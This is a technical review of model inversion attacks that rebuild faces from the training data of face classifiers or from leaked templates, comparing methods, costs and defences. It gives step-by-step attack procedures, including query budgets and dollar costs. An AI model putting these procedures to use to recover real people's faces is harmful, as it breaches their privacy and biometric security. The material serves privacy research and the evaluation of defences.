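Zhou and colleagues conclude in their survey that reconstructions improve with a stronger generative prior and richer access to the classifier. The comparisons here support that, but the search also matters. With the same generator trained on FFHQ, LOMMA raised GMI's accuracy on IR152 from 17.2% to 72.0%. A weak result can therefore be due to a poor search, a poor prior or a classifier that leaks little.

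A prior can also mislead the search. The discriminator is trained on public photographs, so its score favours images that resemble those over images that resemble the private ones. Fang and colleagues report that later attacks dropped the score from the search for this reason, and PLG-MI's search already omits it. Fang and colleagues attribute the low resolution of these attacks to the small and often poor public collections on which attackers train their own generators. A face at 64 by 64 pixels has little fine detail, and training a generator for each new target takes considerable time and computing power, so other attackers turned to pretrained StyleGAN generators.

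## Face reconstruction with a ready-made high-resolution generator

Struppek and colleagues introduced the Plug and Play Attack in 2022. The attacker doesn't need to train a generator, because the attack uses StyleGAN2, a publicly available GAN already trained on FFHQ to produce faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Researchers still test new defences with the attack in 2026, and the later attacks IF-GMI and PPDG-MI build on it.

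StyleGAN2's mapping network turns a random latent code into a second code of 512 numbers, and its synthesis network turns that code into an image. The attack searches over the second code, where it is easier to change one feature of a face without disturbing the others.

### Select, optimise, select again

To reconstruct one person from a FaceScrub classifier, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Draw 2,000 random codes, generate a face from each, and crop and shrink the faces to suit the target classifier. Keep the 200 codes whose faces, averaged with their mirror images, get the highest confidence in the chosen person.
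2. Adjust these codes for 50 steps to bring the classifier's output closer to the chosen person. At each step, show the classifier a random crop that covers 90% to 100% of the image.
3. Cut 100 random patches from each finished face, each covering only 50% to 90% of the image. Average the classifier's confidence over the patches and keep the 50 faces with the highest average.

The last step is needed because nearly all 200 faces end with a confidence close to 1, so confidence on the whole image can't rank them. Struppek and colleagues assume that cropping lowers the score of a fabrication but not that of a good likeness. Under such crops, the scores of the three misleading faces described earlier fell from close to 1.0 to almost 0 on average. The crops in step 3 must differ from those in step 2 or be stronger, because the search has already fitted the faces to the step 2 crops.

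Struppek and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time, against a ResNeSt-101 classifier trained on FaceScrub:

| Change to the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.95% |
| No random crops during the search | 92.48% |
| Random choice of the 200 starting codes | 90.25% |
| No fixed crop around the face | 84.48% |
| All 200 faces kept at the end | 80.46% |
| Discriminator's score added to the loss | 79.43% |
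| Cross-entropy as the identity loss | 76.02% |
| A BigGAN trained on FFHQ instead of StyleGAN2 | 57.66% |

The final selection adds 13.5 points by changing which images count, not by improving any of them. A real attacker would benefit from it too, but it makes results hard to compare between studies that select images differently. The random crops during the search add little, perhaps because the final selection removes many of the images that the crops would have prevented.

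The fixed crop matters because FFHQ pictures show the whole head and some background. An attacker therefore needs a rough idea of how the private photographs are framed. Struppek and colleagues suggest, however, that trying several settings and comparing the results might be enough.

The BigGAN produced poorer faces than StyleGAN2, and the researchers did little to tune it. But a good generator is not enough. With the same StyleGAN2, the Plug and Play Attack reached 88.5% on a ResNet-18, while VMI, an earlier attack that fits a separate model of the latent codes for each person, reached 61.6%.

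### Why one generator serves for many classifiers

KEDMI and PLG-MI use the target classifier's outputs to train their generators, so each new target classifier requires a new generator. The Plug and Play Attack uses a generator trained without the target classifier. This generator only has to be able to produce a face like the target person's, and the classifier's gradient then guides the search towards that face. As in PLG-MI, the search does not use the discriminator's score. To attack another face classifier, the attacker mainly has to adjust the crop and the image size.

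Struppek and colleagues used the same FFHQ generator to attack thirteen FaceScrub classifiers from three architecture families, and attack accuracy ranged from 89.6% to 95.5%. On three CelebA classifiers, attack accuracy ranged from 73.1% to 83.0%. Generating 200 faces of one person took about five minutes on one graphics card. The generator has to cover the right kind of subject, so for dog-breed classifiers they switched to a StyleGAN2 trained on dog pictures and reached 92% to 95%.

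The researchers also tried a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of 1,336 faces from works of art, few of which have dark skin. Attack accuracy fell to 73–80% on FaceScrub and 31–40% on CelebA. The attack revealed features of some people but failed on others, which they attribute to the collection's lack of variety.

The high resolution of the results can be misleading. The target classifiers were trained on 224 by 224 pixel images, many of them enlarged from smaller originals, so the finest details in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel face come from the generator, not the private photographs.

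### Why cross-entropy stalls, and the Poincaré loss

The cross-entropy gradient on the target's logit is the confidence minus 1, so at 99% confidence it is only −0.01. The face therefore changes mostly while the confidence is still low, and features from the random starting code can survive to the end. In one example from Struppek and colleagues, a cross-entropy search that started from a poor match kept most of the original features and still reached high confidence. Larger steps didn't solve the problem, because they either changed little or made other faces unrealistic.

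Their replacement comes from hyperbolic geometry, in which distances inside a ball of radius 1 grow without limit towards the edge:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is 0.9999 in the chosen person's entry and 0 in all others. Using 1 instead of 0.9999 would put v on the edge of the ball, where the formula divides by zero.

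The effect is easiest to see with the logits (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0), which give the first class confidences of 0.67 and 0.993. Dividing by the sum gives u = (0.67, 0.33, 0) in both cases, so the Poincaré loss is the same, about 9.2. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor raises the confidence but earns no reward. The gradient also lasts longer:

| Gradient on the first logit | At (2, 1, 0) | At (10, 5, 0) |
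|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.33 | −0.007 |
| Poincaré loss | −0.50 | −0.10 |

With 530 people, the difference is greater still. If the target's logit is 20 and every other logit is either 1 or −1, the confidence is practically 1, but the target's entry in u is only 20/549, or about 0.036. That is far from 0.9999, so the search can continue long after softmax has saturated.

In the comparison above, the Poincaré loss raised attack accuracy from 76.0% with cross-entropy to 94.0%, even though the cross-entropy attack used the best of three step sizes. The Poincaré loss has the same purpose as PLG-MI's max-margin loss and LOMMA's logit loss, which also work on logits instead of confidence.

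### IF-GMI: searching inside the generator

The Plug and Play Attack feeds a single code of 512 numbers to every layer of the synthesis network. If no such code produces the target's face, the search can't find that face, whatever loss it uses. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces IF-GMI (intermediate features enhanced generative model inversion), an attack that also adjusts the numbers passed between the generator's layers.

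The attacker first optimises the code as before, then splits the synthesis network into blocks and runs the first one. The attacker adjusts that block's output, the intermediate features, together with the code, using the Poincaré loss on the finished image, then passes the result through the next block and repeats the process. Early blocks mostly control pose, face shape and hair, while later ones control finer details. To keep the image from degrading, the attacker limits the sum of the features' absolute changes from their starting values (an l₁ ball).

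The gain is largest when the generator's training images differ most from the private ones:

| Target classifier | Generator trained on | Plug and Play | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96.2% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-18, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 62.8% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | FFHQ | 80.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | MetFaces | 39.6% | 78.4% |

(The paper's text gives the gain in the second row as 15.1%, which doesn't match its own results table.)

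More freedom also gives the search more ways to exploit the classifier's quirks, so it is useful to have a measure that doesn't depend on a classifier trained on the private data. Qiu and colleagues used FaceNet, a face recognition network trained on other photographs, to measure the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest private photograph of the same person. In the second row, the average distance fell from 1.035 to 0.838, which suggests that the reconstructions did become more like the private photographs. But PLG-MI had a smaller distance, 0.796, in the same test with an attack accuracy of only 43.8%, so the two measures can rank attacks differently.

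The limit on movement contributed very little. On the first 100 people of CelebA, attack accuracy was 80.3% without the intermediate features, 94.5% with them and 94.7% with the limit added. The number of blocks searched mattered more, because searching too many can overfit the target. Qiu and colleagues chose the number by running trial attacks on ten people and comparing attack accuracy. A real attacker couldn't do that, because the model that measures attack accuracy is trained on the private photographs.

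### PPDG-MI: retraining the generator on its own results

A generator trained on public photographs may be able to produce the target's face but do so very rarely. In *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by mixing private photographs into the public data. Attacks worked better the closer the mixture came to the private data. An attacker has no private photographs, so the paper's method, PPDG-MI, uses reconstructions instead.

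The attacker runs the Plug and Play Attack once and keeps the reconstructions whose confidence best survives random transformations. For each of these, the attacker looks for a similar face that the generator produces readily:

minimise over z: LPIPS(x̂, G(z)) − λ · D(G(z))

x̂ is the reconstruction, LPIPS is a measure of how different two images look, and D is the discriminator's score, which serves as a rough indicator of how common such a face is among the generator's outputs. The attacker then fixes z and changes the generator's weights slightly, so that the same code now gives a face closer to x̂. After this the generator produces faces like x̂ more often, and the attacker runs the search again.

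Peng and colleagues got better results by matching groups of reconstructions instead of single ones. The best version raised attack accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5 points on three CelebA classifiers and by 3.8 to 8.4 points on three FaceScrub classifiers. Further rounds of retraining improved the results further. Removing the discriminator's score lowered attack accuracy by roughly 13% to 22%.

All the information about the target person in the reconstructions comes from the classifier and the first search. Retraining makes a promising region of faces easier to reach but adds no evidence about which region is right. If the first round settled on the wrong face, the second would presumably tend toward the same face. The method is also less convenient than the Plug and Play Attack because the attacker retrains the generator separately for each person, which took about as long as the attack itself in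 the best version.

### Why the generator helps: a geometric account

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels looks like noise, whether the loss is cross-entropy or Poincaré. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how a search guided by such gradients can still arrive at a face. The images a generator can produce form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel values. Searching over latent codes discards the parts of the gradient that point away from this surface.

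Suppose an image has three pixels and the generator has one latent number. Raising that number by 1 brightens the first two pixels by 1 each and leaves the third unchanged. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (3, 1, 5), the classifier is most sensitive to the third pixel, but the generator can't change it. The gradient with respect to the latent number is 3 + 1 = 4, so the search darkens the first two pixels equally, and the third pixel's gradient of 5 has no effect.

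For a generator with many latent numbers, let J be the matrix whose columns show how the image changes when each of them changes, and let g be the gradient with respect to the pixels. A step of size η in the latent code changes the image by about

−η J Jᵀ g

Any part of g at right angles to all the columns of J disappears. What remains lies along the surface, so to a first approximation the image stays among those the generator can produce. (J Jᵀ is not an exact projection, because it also stretches directions in which the image responds strongly to the code.)

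Peng and colleagues measure how much of the gradient lies along the surface with an alignment score, ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖, where P is the exact projection. The score is 1 for a gradient entirely along the surface and about √(k/d) for a random one, where k is the number of latent values and d the number of pixel values. For StyleGAN2 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the random score is √(512/150,528), or 0.058. Gradients from ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher, and their scores stayed low throughout the search while the confidence rose. Most of the gradient therefore pointed towards changes that could not occur in a face.

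### Testing whether alignment increases leakage

If this account is right, a classifier whose gradients lie closer to the surface should leak more. To test this, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a FaceNet classifier for 100 people from CelebA, at 64 by 64 pixels, with an added reward for alignment. They estimated the surface with the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and attacked with GMI using LOMMA's logit loss and a StyleGAN:

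| Classifier | Alignment during training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

The squared score is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the surface, which equals 1 minus the ratio that Srinivas and colleagues used for robust classifiers. This share is 2% for a random gradient, about 3% for the ordinary classifier, and about 11% for model B.

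The evidence for the hypothesis is modest. Almost doubling the score raised attack accuracy by less than 3 points, and the researchers ran only one attack on each model. Models A and B do support the hypothesis, since they leaked more despite being less accurate, and less accurate classifiers usually leak less. Model C leaked much less than the ordinary classifier, which Peng and colleagues attribute to C's lower accuracy. Alignment and accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Leakage rose and fell in the same way with a second architecture, IR152. Testing this at higher resolution was impractical, because storing the surface directions for about 2,700 small images already took 30 gigabytes.

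In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues kept the classifiers the same and changed the attack. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 50 altered copies of the image, so that directions that differed between copies would largely cancel out. They called this AlignMI and tried it with the Plug and Play Attack on three architectures, each trained on CelebA and on FaceScrub. Adding random noise to the copies raised attack accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 points, while cropping, flipping and slightly rotating them raised it by 5.2 to 12.7 points. The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long.

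In the case they examined, both kinds of averaging also raised the alignment score. Averaging over crops and rotations helped more than averaging over noisy copies, but possibly for a reason other than alignment. It favours faces that score well under many transformations, which helps for the same reason random crops do, whether or not alignment improves. The noisy copies are therefore a cleaner test of the geometric account. At 64 by 64 pixels the results were mixed, and neither kind of averaging improved KEDMI with LOMMA when its generator was trained on FFHQ.

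### How much an undefended ResNet-152 leaks

A ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub has become a common reference point for defences. The usual judge is an Inception-v3 network. Two studies from 2026 attacked the undefended model again: *Confidently Wrong*, by Zhang and colleagues, and *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, by Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026). The table compares their results for the Plug and Play Attack with earlier ones:

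| Study | Year | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 2022 | 92.7% |
| Peng and colleagues (PPDG-MI) | 2024 | 77.9% |
| Peng and colleagues (geometric account) | 2025 | 57.9% |
| Torp and colleagues | 2026 | 88.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 85.9% |

Torp and colleagues also report 84% for a standard ResNet-152 in a separate comparison. Zhang and colleagues measured 87.3% with PPDG-MI, only slightly more than with the Plug and Play Attack, whose result had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points over three runs. The 2026 figures for this model therefore range from about 84% to 88%.

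The spread across all five studies is much wider. The 2025 study left out the final selection, but that step added only 13.5 points in the 2022 ablation, so its absence probably explains only part of the gap. The target classifiers' test accuracy doesn't explain the differences, since the 2022 model reached 93.7% and leaked more than the 2026 models, which reached 95.8% and 96.4%. A defence that lowers attack accuracy to 50% would look much stronger against the 2022 baseline than against the 2025 one, so its effect has to be measured against an undefended model from the same study.

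## Withholding the scores, and attacks that see only the label

The Plug and Play Attack and its successors follow the target classifier's gradient, so they need its weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and only answer queries. It can also return less information in each answer, or answer fewer queries.

### What each restriction takes away

Rounding the scores hides small changes in confidence, and this was enough to stop the score-based search of 2015. Honest users lose little, since few decisions depend on the difference between 0.91 and 0.93. But rounded scores usually still reveal the predicted class, so an attack that needs only the label still works.

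Returning only the top class removes the scores altogether. This hurts honest users more, because they can no longer tell a near-certain match from a near tie between two people. An application can no longer reject weak matches or send them to a person for checking.

Perturbation defences still return scores but alter them first. *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) passes the scores through a second network that makes them more alike across inputs. This raised the error of an inversion attack by a factor of up to 4 and lowered classification accuracy by less than 0.4%. *Purifier* (2022) reports a similar increase in attack error on FaceScrub. Another defence in the survey by Zhou and colleagues uses an inversion model's gradients to choose the perturbation that most increases the attacker's error.

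The purification results concern a fairly weak attack, which trains a network to rebuild an image from its scores. When other researchers used this attack to recover people from a CelebA classifier's training data, attack accuracy was below 2%. Purification also hardly changes the classifier's accuracy, so it presumably leaves nearly all labels unchanged and does little against an attacker who ignores the scores.

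Query limits make any search slower or more expensive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, put the price of commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call. They add that a provider could easily detect a search because the attacker sends many similar faces in a row. A strict limit would also affect honest customers with large photo collections.

### What an attacker can do with scores

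*Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents RLB-MI, which replaces the gradient with trial and error. A reinforcement learning agent, a network that learns from rewards, proposes latent codes for a generator trained on public faces. The reward rises with the target classifier's confidence score for the chosen person and with the gap between that score and the highest score for anyone else. After 40,000 rounds, the attacker keeps the image with the highest score for the chosen person.

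In the general design, each round blends the agent's proposal with a random starting code and scores both the proposal and the blend. This takes two queries per round, or 80,000 per person. But in the main experiments the starting code has a weight of zero, so the two images are identical and half the queries are redundant.

On three CelebA classifiers, RLB-MI reached attack accuracies of 66% to 80%, while KEDMI, which has access to the weights, reached 70% to 77%. MIRROR, an earlier score-based attack that searches for latent codes with a genetic algorithm, reached 41% to 57%. *PPO-MI* (2025) applies a different reinforcement learning algorithm from RLB-MI's to the same problem.

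Li and colleagues reduced the number of queries with an attack called SMILE, which they tested on publicly available classifiers that recognize 2,622 to 10,575 people. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target and records the scores. The attacker uses these faces and scores to train a surrogate, a local classifier that imitates the target, starting from a face recognition network trained on other people. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate to get a starting face, and improves that face with 1,000 more queries to the target.

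The difficulty is that generated faces are spread very unevenly over the people the target knows. In one test, 20,000 faces from a CelebA generator left 66% of 8,631 people without a single face assigned to them. SMILE therefore gives more weight to rare classes. It counts how often each person appears among the ten highest scores for any face, and weights a face whose top match has count n by

0.1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹)

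A face whose top match appears only once gets a weight of 0.53, and one whose top match appears 30 times gets 0.10.

The first person costs 3,500 queries, and each further person 1,000. At $0.001 per query, 50 people cost about $53, compared with $4,000 for RLB-MI. The table shows attack accuracy on 49 people per classifier, with the range for SMILE covering different surrogates:

| Target classifier and its private data | Generator trained on | RLB-MI | SMILE | Plug and Play (white-box) |
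|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VGGFace2 | FFHQ | 63% | 69–74% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, VGGFace2 | CelebA | 43% | 39–44% | 100% |
| Inception V1, VGGFace2 | FFHQ | 71% | 80–90% | 100% |
| SphereFace, CASIA | FFHQ | 16% | 38–59% | 59% |

Keeping the weights secret therefore helped a lot in the second row but hardly at all in the last. RLB-MI's figures may be too high, because Li and colleagues found that the evaluation classifier accepted some of its badly distorted images with high confidence.

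### BREP-MI: finding the middle of a class from its edges

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first model inversion attack that needs only labels. The attack, BREP-MI, uses a latent code's distance from the class boundary in place of the classifier's confidence. If the code can change a lot in every direction without changing the label, the face generated from it should be typical of the class.

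The attacker draws random codes until the target classifier assigns one of the generated faces to the chosen person, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius R around the current code z, starting with R = 2. Generate a face from each and ask the target for its label.
2. If all 32 faces get the chosen label, record z as the best code so far and multiply R by 1.3.
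3. Otherwise, move z away from the points with other labels. If the new code falls outside the class, undo the move and draw new points.
4. Stop when 1,000 iterations pass without all the points on the current sphere getting the chosen label.

The direction in step 3 is

m = (1/N) Σ Φ(z + R·u_n) · u_n

where N is the number of points and u_n is the direction of point n. Φ is 0 if the point has the chosen label and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the latent code has only two numbers and the attacker tests four points, to the right, above, to the left and below. If the left and lower points get other labels, they contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), so m = (0.25, 0.25) and the code moves up and to the right. The step size is R/3, up to a maximum of 3, so at R = 2 the code changes by about 0.17 in each direction.

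Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, the expected direction approaches the true gradient as R grows. With a curved boundary, a large sphere also takes in distant bends, so beyond some radius the estimate gets worse. The results for 300 people from a CelebA classifier fit this:

| Radius | People for whom the search got this far | Attack accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 23% |
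| 4.39 | 100% | 56% |
| 7.43 | 100% | 72% |
| 12.55 | 71% | 80% |
| 16.31 | 20% | 70% |
| 21.21 | 2% | 60% |

An attacker can't tell which radius is best without photographs of the target, but few searches reached a radius that made the attack worse. BREP-MI's overall accuracy on this classifier was 76%, compared with 82% for KEDMI and 32% for GMI, which both use the weights. Kahla and colleagues suggest that GMI does worse because, unlike BREP-MI and KEDMI, it doesn't test neighbouring codes.

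A representative image reportedly takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries, but a complete run takes many more, since the last 1,000 unsuccessful iterations alone use 32,000. A later count was 17.98 million queries for 300 people, or about 60,000 each. If a service allowed 60 queries a minute, the queries for one person would take about 17 hours.

### LOKT: training a substitute to attack

BREP-MI has to query the target at every step. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023), from the group behind LOMMA, introduces LOKT, which uses the target's labels to train new classifiers and attacks those instead.

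Training such a surrogate simply on public photographs labeled by the target works badly, because the target assigns very few photographs to some of the people it was trained to recognize. A KEDMI attack on a surrogate trained this way reached only 6% attack accuracy. Evening out the classes with altered copies of photographs raised this to 10%.

LOKT instead generates its own examples, with three networks that learn together:

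- The generator G turns a latent code z and a requested class y into a face.
- The discriminator D works as in other GANs, with unlabelled public photographs as the real images.
- A classifier C, which shares most of its layers with D, learns to predict the label that the target gives each generated face.

C learns from the target's label rather than the requested one. This matters early in training, when G's output doesn't yet depend on the requested class and the target assigns almost none of its faces to that class. G learns to produce faces that D classifies as photographs and C assigns to the requested class y. The gradients for this come from C because the target returns none. As G improves, it produces more examples of the rare classes, which improves C. With C as the surrogate, the same KEDMI attack reached 42%.

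The attacker then has G generate another 500,000 faces, 500 for each of 1,000 people, gets the target's labels for them, and trains three larger surrogates. Because the attacker owns the surrogates, any white-box attack will run on them without further queries to the target. Nguyen and colleagues use PLG-MI, with G as its generator.

A face that scores highly on a surrogate tends to score highly on the target too, even though the attacker never sees the target's scores. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this happens because networks learn the common patterns of a class first. Typical faces therefore reach high confidence early in the surrogate's training, and most of them also get high confidence from the target. When the researchers checked the target's hidden scores, few faces with more than 90% confidence on the surrogate had low confidence on the target.

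*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) also learns from the target's labels, but uses them to train a diffusion model on public images. This model then generates a face from noise and a requested label, without searching.

LOKT used 12.66 million queries in the CelebA tests, 30% fewer than BREP-MI needed for the 300 people attacked. LOKT has to train its generator and surrogates even for a single target, while BREP-MI needs more queries for each additional person, so LOKT uses fewer queries only for attacks on more than about 210 people. Across all 1,000 people in the classifier, LOKT's total works out to about 12,700 queries per person.

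### When the classifier knows thousands of people

BREP-MI can't start until the classifier assigns the chosen label to a generated face, and LOKT needs examples of each class. Both conditions are hard to meet when there are thousands of classes. Li and colleagues found that, across 40,000 generated faces, the classifier never assigned the labels of more than half of the 8,631 people in VGGFace2.

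They therefore changed the goal from recovering a particular person to recovering as many people as possible with few queries. They trained SMILE's surrogates on labels alone and attacked 49 people to whom the target assigned many generated faces. Depending on the target, the surrogate and the generator, attack accuracy ranged from 16% to 39% with 2,500 queries in total, and from 24% to 55% with 20,000. At the price quoted above, the 2,500 queries cost $2.50 and yielded between 8 and 19 accepted faces, though the attacker couldn't freely choose which people to recover.

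Some people are more exposed than others whichever generator the attacker uses. Of the 300 people to whom the classifier assigned the most faces from a CelebA generator, 63 were also among the top 300 for an FFHQ generator. If the two lists were unrelated, about 10 people would be on both.

### Changing the labels themselves

To stop an attacker who sees only labels, a defence has to change some of them. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested one such defence, the Stealthy Shield Defense, on an iris classifier stored at reduced numerical precision. It alters the output probabilities without retraining the model. BREP-MI's success fell from 63% to 37%, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 92.8% to 87.6%, so honest users got about 70% more wrong answers.

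*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes keeping the released prediction constant throughout a neighbourhood of each input. Small changes to an image would then reveal nothing. But BREP-MI enlarges its sphere as the attack proceeds, so the protected neighbourhood would have to be large compared with the attacker's steps.

### How much the labels still leak

Nguyen and colleagues compared both label-only attacks with PLG-MI running on the target's own weights:

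| Target classifier and its private data | Public data | BREP-MI | LOKT | PLG-MI (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet64, CelebA | CelebA | 74% | 94% | 99% |
| IR152, CelebA | CelebA | 71% | 92% | 100% |
| VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 57% | 87% | 97% |
| FaceNet64, CelebA | FFHQ | 43% | 62% | 95% |
| FaceNet64, FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40% | 59% | 93% |
| FaceNet64, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37% | 54% | 89% |

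Hiding both the weights and the scores lowered the attacker's success rate by 5 to 10 points in the first three rows and by 33 to 35 points in the others. The larger drop is probably closer to what a real attacker would face, since the first three rows take both sets of photographs from CelebA. Even so, the evaluation classifier accepted more than half of LOKT's faces in every row.

These gaps reflect the combined effect of hiding the weights and the scores. Comparing RLB-MI, which uses scores, with BREP-MI, which uses only labels, is a fairer test of hiding the scores alone, because neither uses the weights. In tests by Han and colleagues, BREP-MI was 7 to 8 points less accurate than RLB-MI on CelebA classifiers, but only 2 points less accurate with an FFHQ generator. LOKT, which also uses only labels, did better than RLB-MI on comparable CelebA classifiers.

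Liu and Zhu repeated the comparison in 2026 on ResNet-50 classifiers for three kinds of image, counting a reconstruction only if both the target and an independent classifier accepted it:

| Private images | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 58% | 52% |
| Irises | 91% | 66% |
| Palm prints | 54% | 20% |

Withholding the scores protected palm prints fairly well but faces hardly at all. For faces, it mainly raises the cost of an attack. At $0.001 per query, attacking one person with SMILE, which uses scores, costs $3.50, while a complete run of BREP-MI, which uses only labels, costs about $60, although the two figures come from different classifiers.

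## Face recognition systems that compare embeddings

Every attack described so far targets a classifier with one output per person. Most deployed face recognition systems instead compute an embedding of a face, often 512 numbers, and compare it with one stored when the person enrolled. This stored embedding, called the person's template, is the private data at risk.

### Thresholds instead of classes

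Systems commonly compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, and the system accepts a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the stored template is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 0.4. A new photograph of the same person with embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and passes, while a stranger's photograph with embedding (0.8, −0.6) scores 0 and fails. A softmax classifier must distribute a total probability of 1 among the people it was trained on, whereas this system can reject a face altogether.

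The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) write in *From Measurement to Mitigation* that the usual target is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000, a search through a million templates would return about 100 false matches.

The operator can enrol a new person just by storing another template, whereas a closed-set classifier would need retraining. Enrolled people need not appear in the training data, which typically comes from public collections. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore consider closed-set attacks a poor match for real deployments.

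Classifiers and systems that compare embeddings are mathematically similar. LOMMA's logit for person c is p · w_c, the dot product of a face's feature vector and the classifier's weight vector for that person. If both vectors have length 1, this is their cosine similarity, so w_c works much like a template. But w_c comes from training on that person's photographs, and anyone who obtains the classifier gets a weight vector for every person in it. An embedding network's weights contain no templates of enrolled users, so an attacker has to get those elsewhere.

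### From a template back to a face

In template inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a face from a leaked template, which holds hundreds of numbers computed from a photograph of the target. The template gives the attacker more information than the name of a class would. The attacker usually also needs to run the same embedding network on other images, but does not necessarily need to see its weights.

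An attacker can learn to map templates to faces by running public photographs through the network and training an inverter on the resulting pairs of templates and images. The inverter then turns any leaked template from that system into a face in a single pass. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) maps the template to a latent code for a pretrained StyleGAN3, after first predicting descriptions of the eyes, nose and mouth from the template. These descriptions can't add information about the person beyond what the template contains, but they may help the generator use it.

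The alternative is to search separately for each target, adjusting an image or latent code until its embedding matches the template. Attacking a new recognition system this way requires no training, but every face takes a new search. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) reports 111 seconds per face for one such search and 2.6 seconds for its own learned mapping, FEM. Training FEM took 20 passes through the training photographs, one of which took 3 hours. If all passes took equally long, training took 60 hours, and FEM saves time only for an attacker with more than about 2,000 templates to invert.

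FEM keeps its training fairly light by leaving the image generator unchanged. It trains a small network to translate the target system's embeddings into those of another recognition network, which a ready-made diffusion model accepts as input. Most learned mappings still work for only one system. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) aims to invert embeddings from several systems with a single model, including some systems not used in training.

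### A search through eigenfaces

*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who doesn't have the template and can only submit images and read the system's similarity score between each one and a chosen enrolled person.

To keep the search manageable, the method, DarkerBB, describes faces with 1,024 numbers instead of pixels. A principal component analysis of the FFHQ photographs gives an average face μ and 1,024 eigenfaces e_i, the patterns in which those photographs vary most. Every candidate is then

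image(c) = μ + Σ c_i e_i

and the search adjusts the coefficients c. It starts from the average face. At each step it picks a random direction u, queries the system at c + u and c − u, and updates

c ← c + η · k · (s(c + u) − s(c − u)) / (2σ) · u

where k is 1,024, σ is the scale of the random steps (0.3) and η is the learning rate. The search thus moves towards whichever image scored higher, and further if the difference was large.

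DarkerBB uses ten trial runs of 500 steps to find a good starting point for a main run of 15,000 steps, for a total of 20,000 steps and 40,000 queries per face. The score-based search of 2015, which changed one pixel at a time, would have needed about as many queries for just two gradients. But DarkerBB also needs finely graded scores, so rounding them or strictly limiting queries could stop it.

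### A mapping built from layers

Shen, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBFTI* that earlier reconstructions often passed a recognition system's check but had errors in the features people look at. Their method therefore divides the face into layers. Four small generators produce the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth from the template, and a fifth produces the skin. A larger generator, which also receives the template, combines these parts and adds hair and background. Shen and colleagues train the five small generators first, then the larger one, and finally all six together, on the 70,000 photographs of FFHQ.

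Without the second use of the template, the attacked system matched 14.4% of reconstructions to other photographs of the same person, down from 95.1%.

Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the embedding network but not see inside it. However, one of their training losses compares the original template with the template of the reconstruction. Training a generator on that loss normally requires the network's gradient, so the results may instead describe an attacker who has the weights.

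### A diffusion model steered by the template

DiffMI searches separately for each target and uses a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. The model turns a block of random noise into a 256-by-256-pixel face. The attacker prepares a set of 1,000 noise blocks once, each chosen because it closely follows a normal distribution and produces a face that a detector recognises. For each template, the attacker picks the three blocks whose faces match it best and adjusts them one after another using the network's gradient. A limit on the total change keeps the noise close to what the diffusion model can handle.

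The search stops once the similarity reaches 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the system. Wang and colleagues based this limit on the highest similarity they found between two real photographs of the same person. When the search continued past the limit, the similarity on the attacked system still rose slightly, but other systems recognised the reconstructions less well.

### Matches on a system outside the attack

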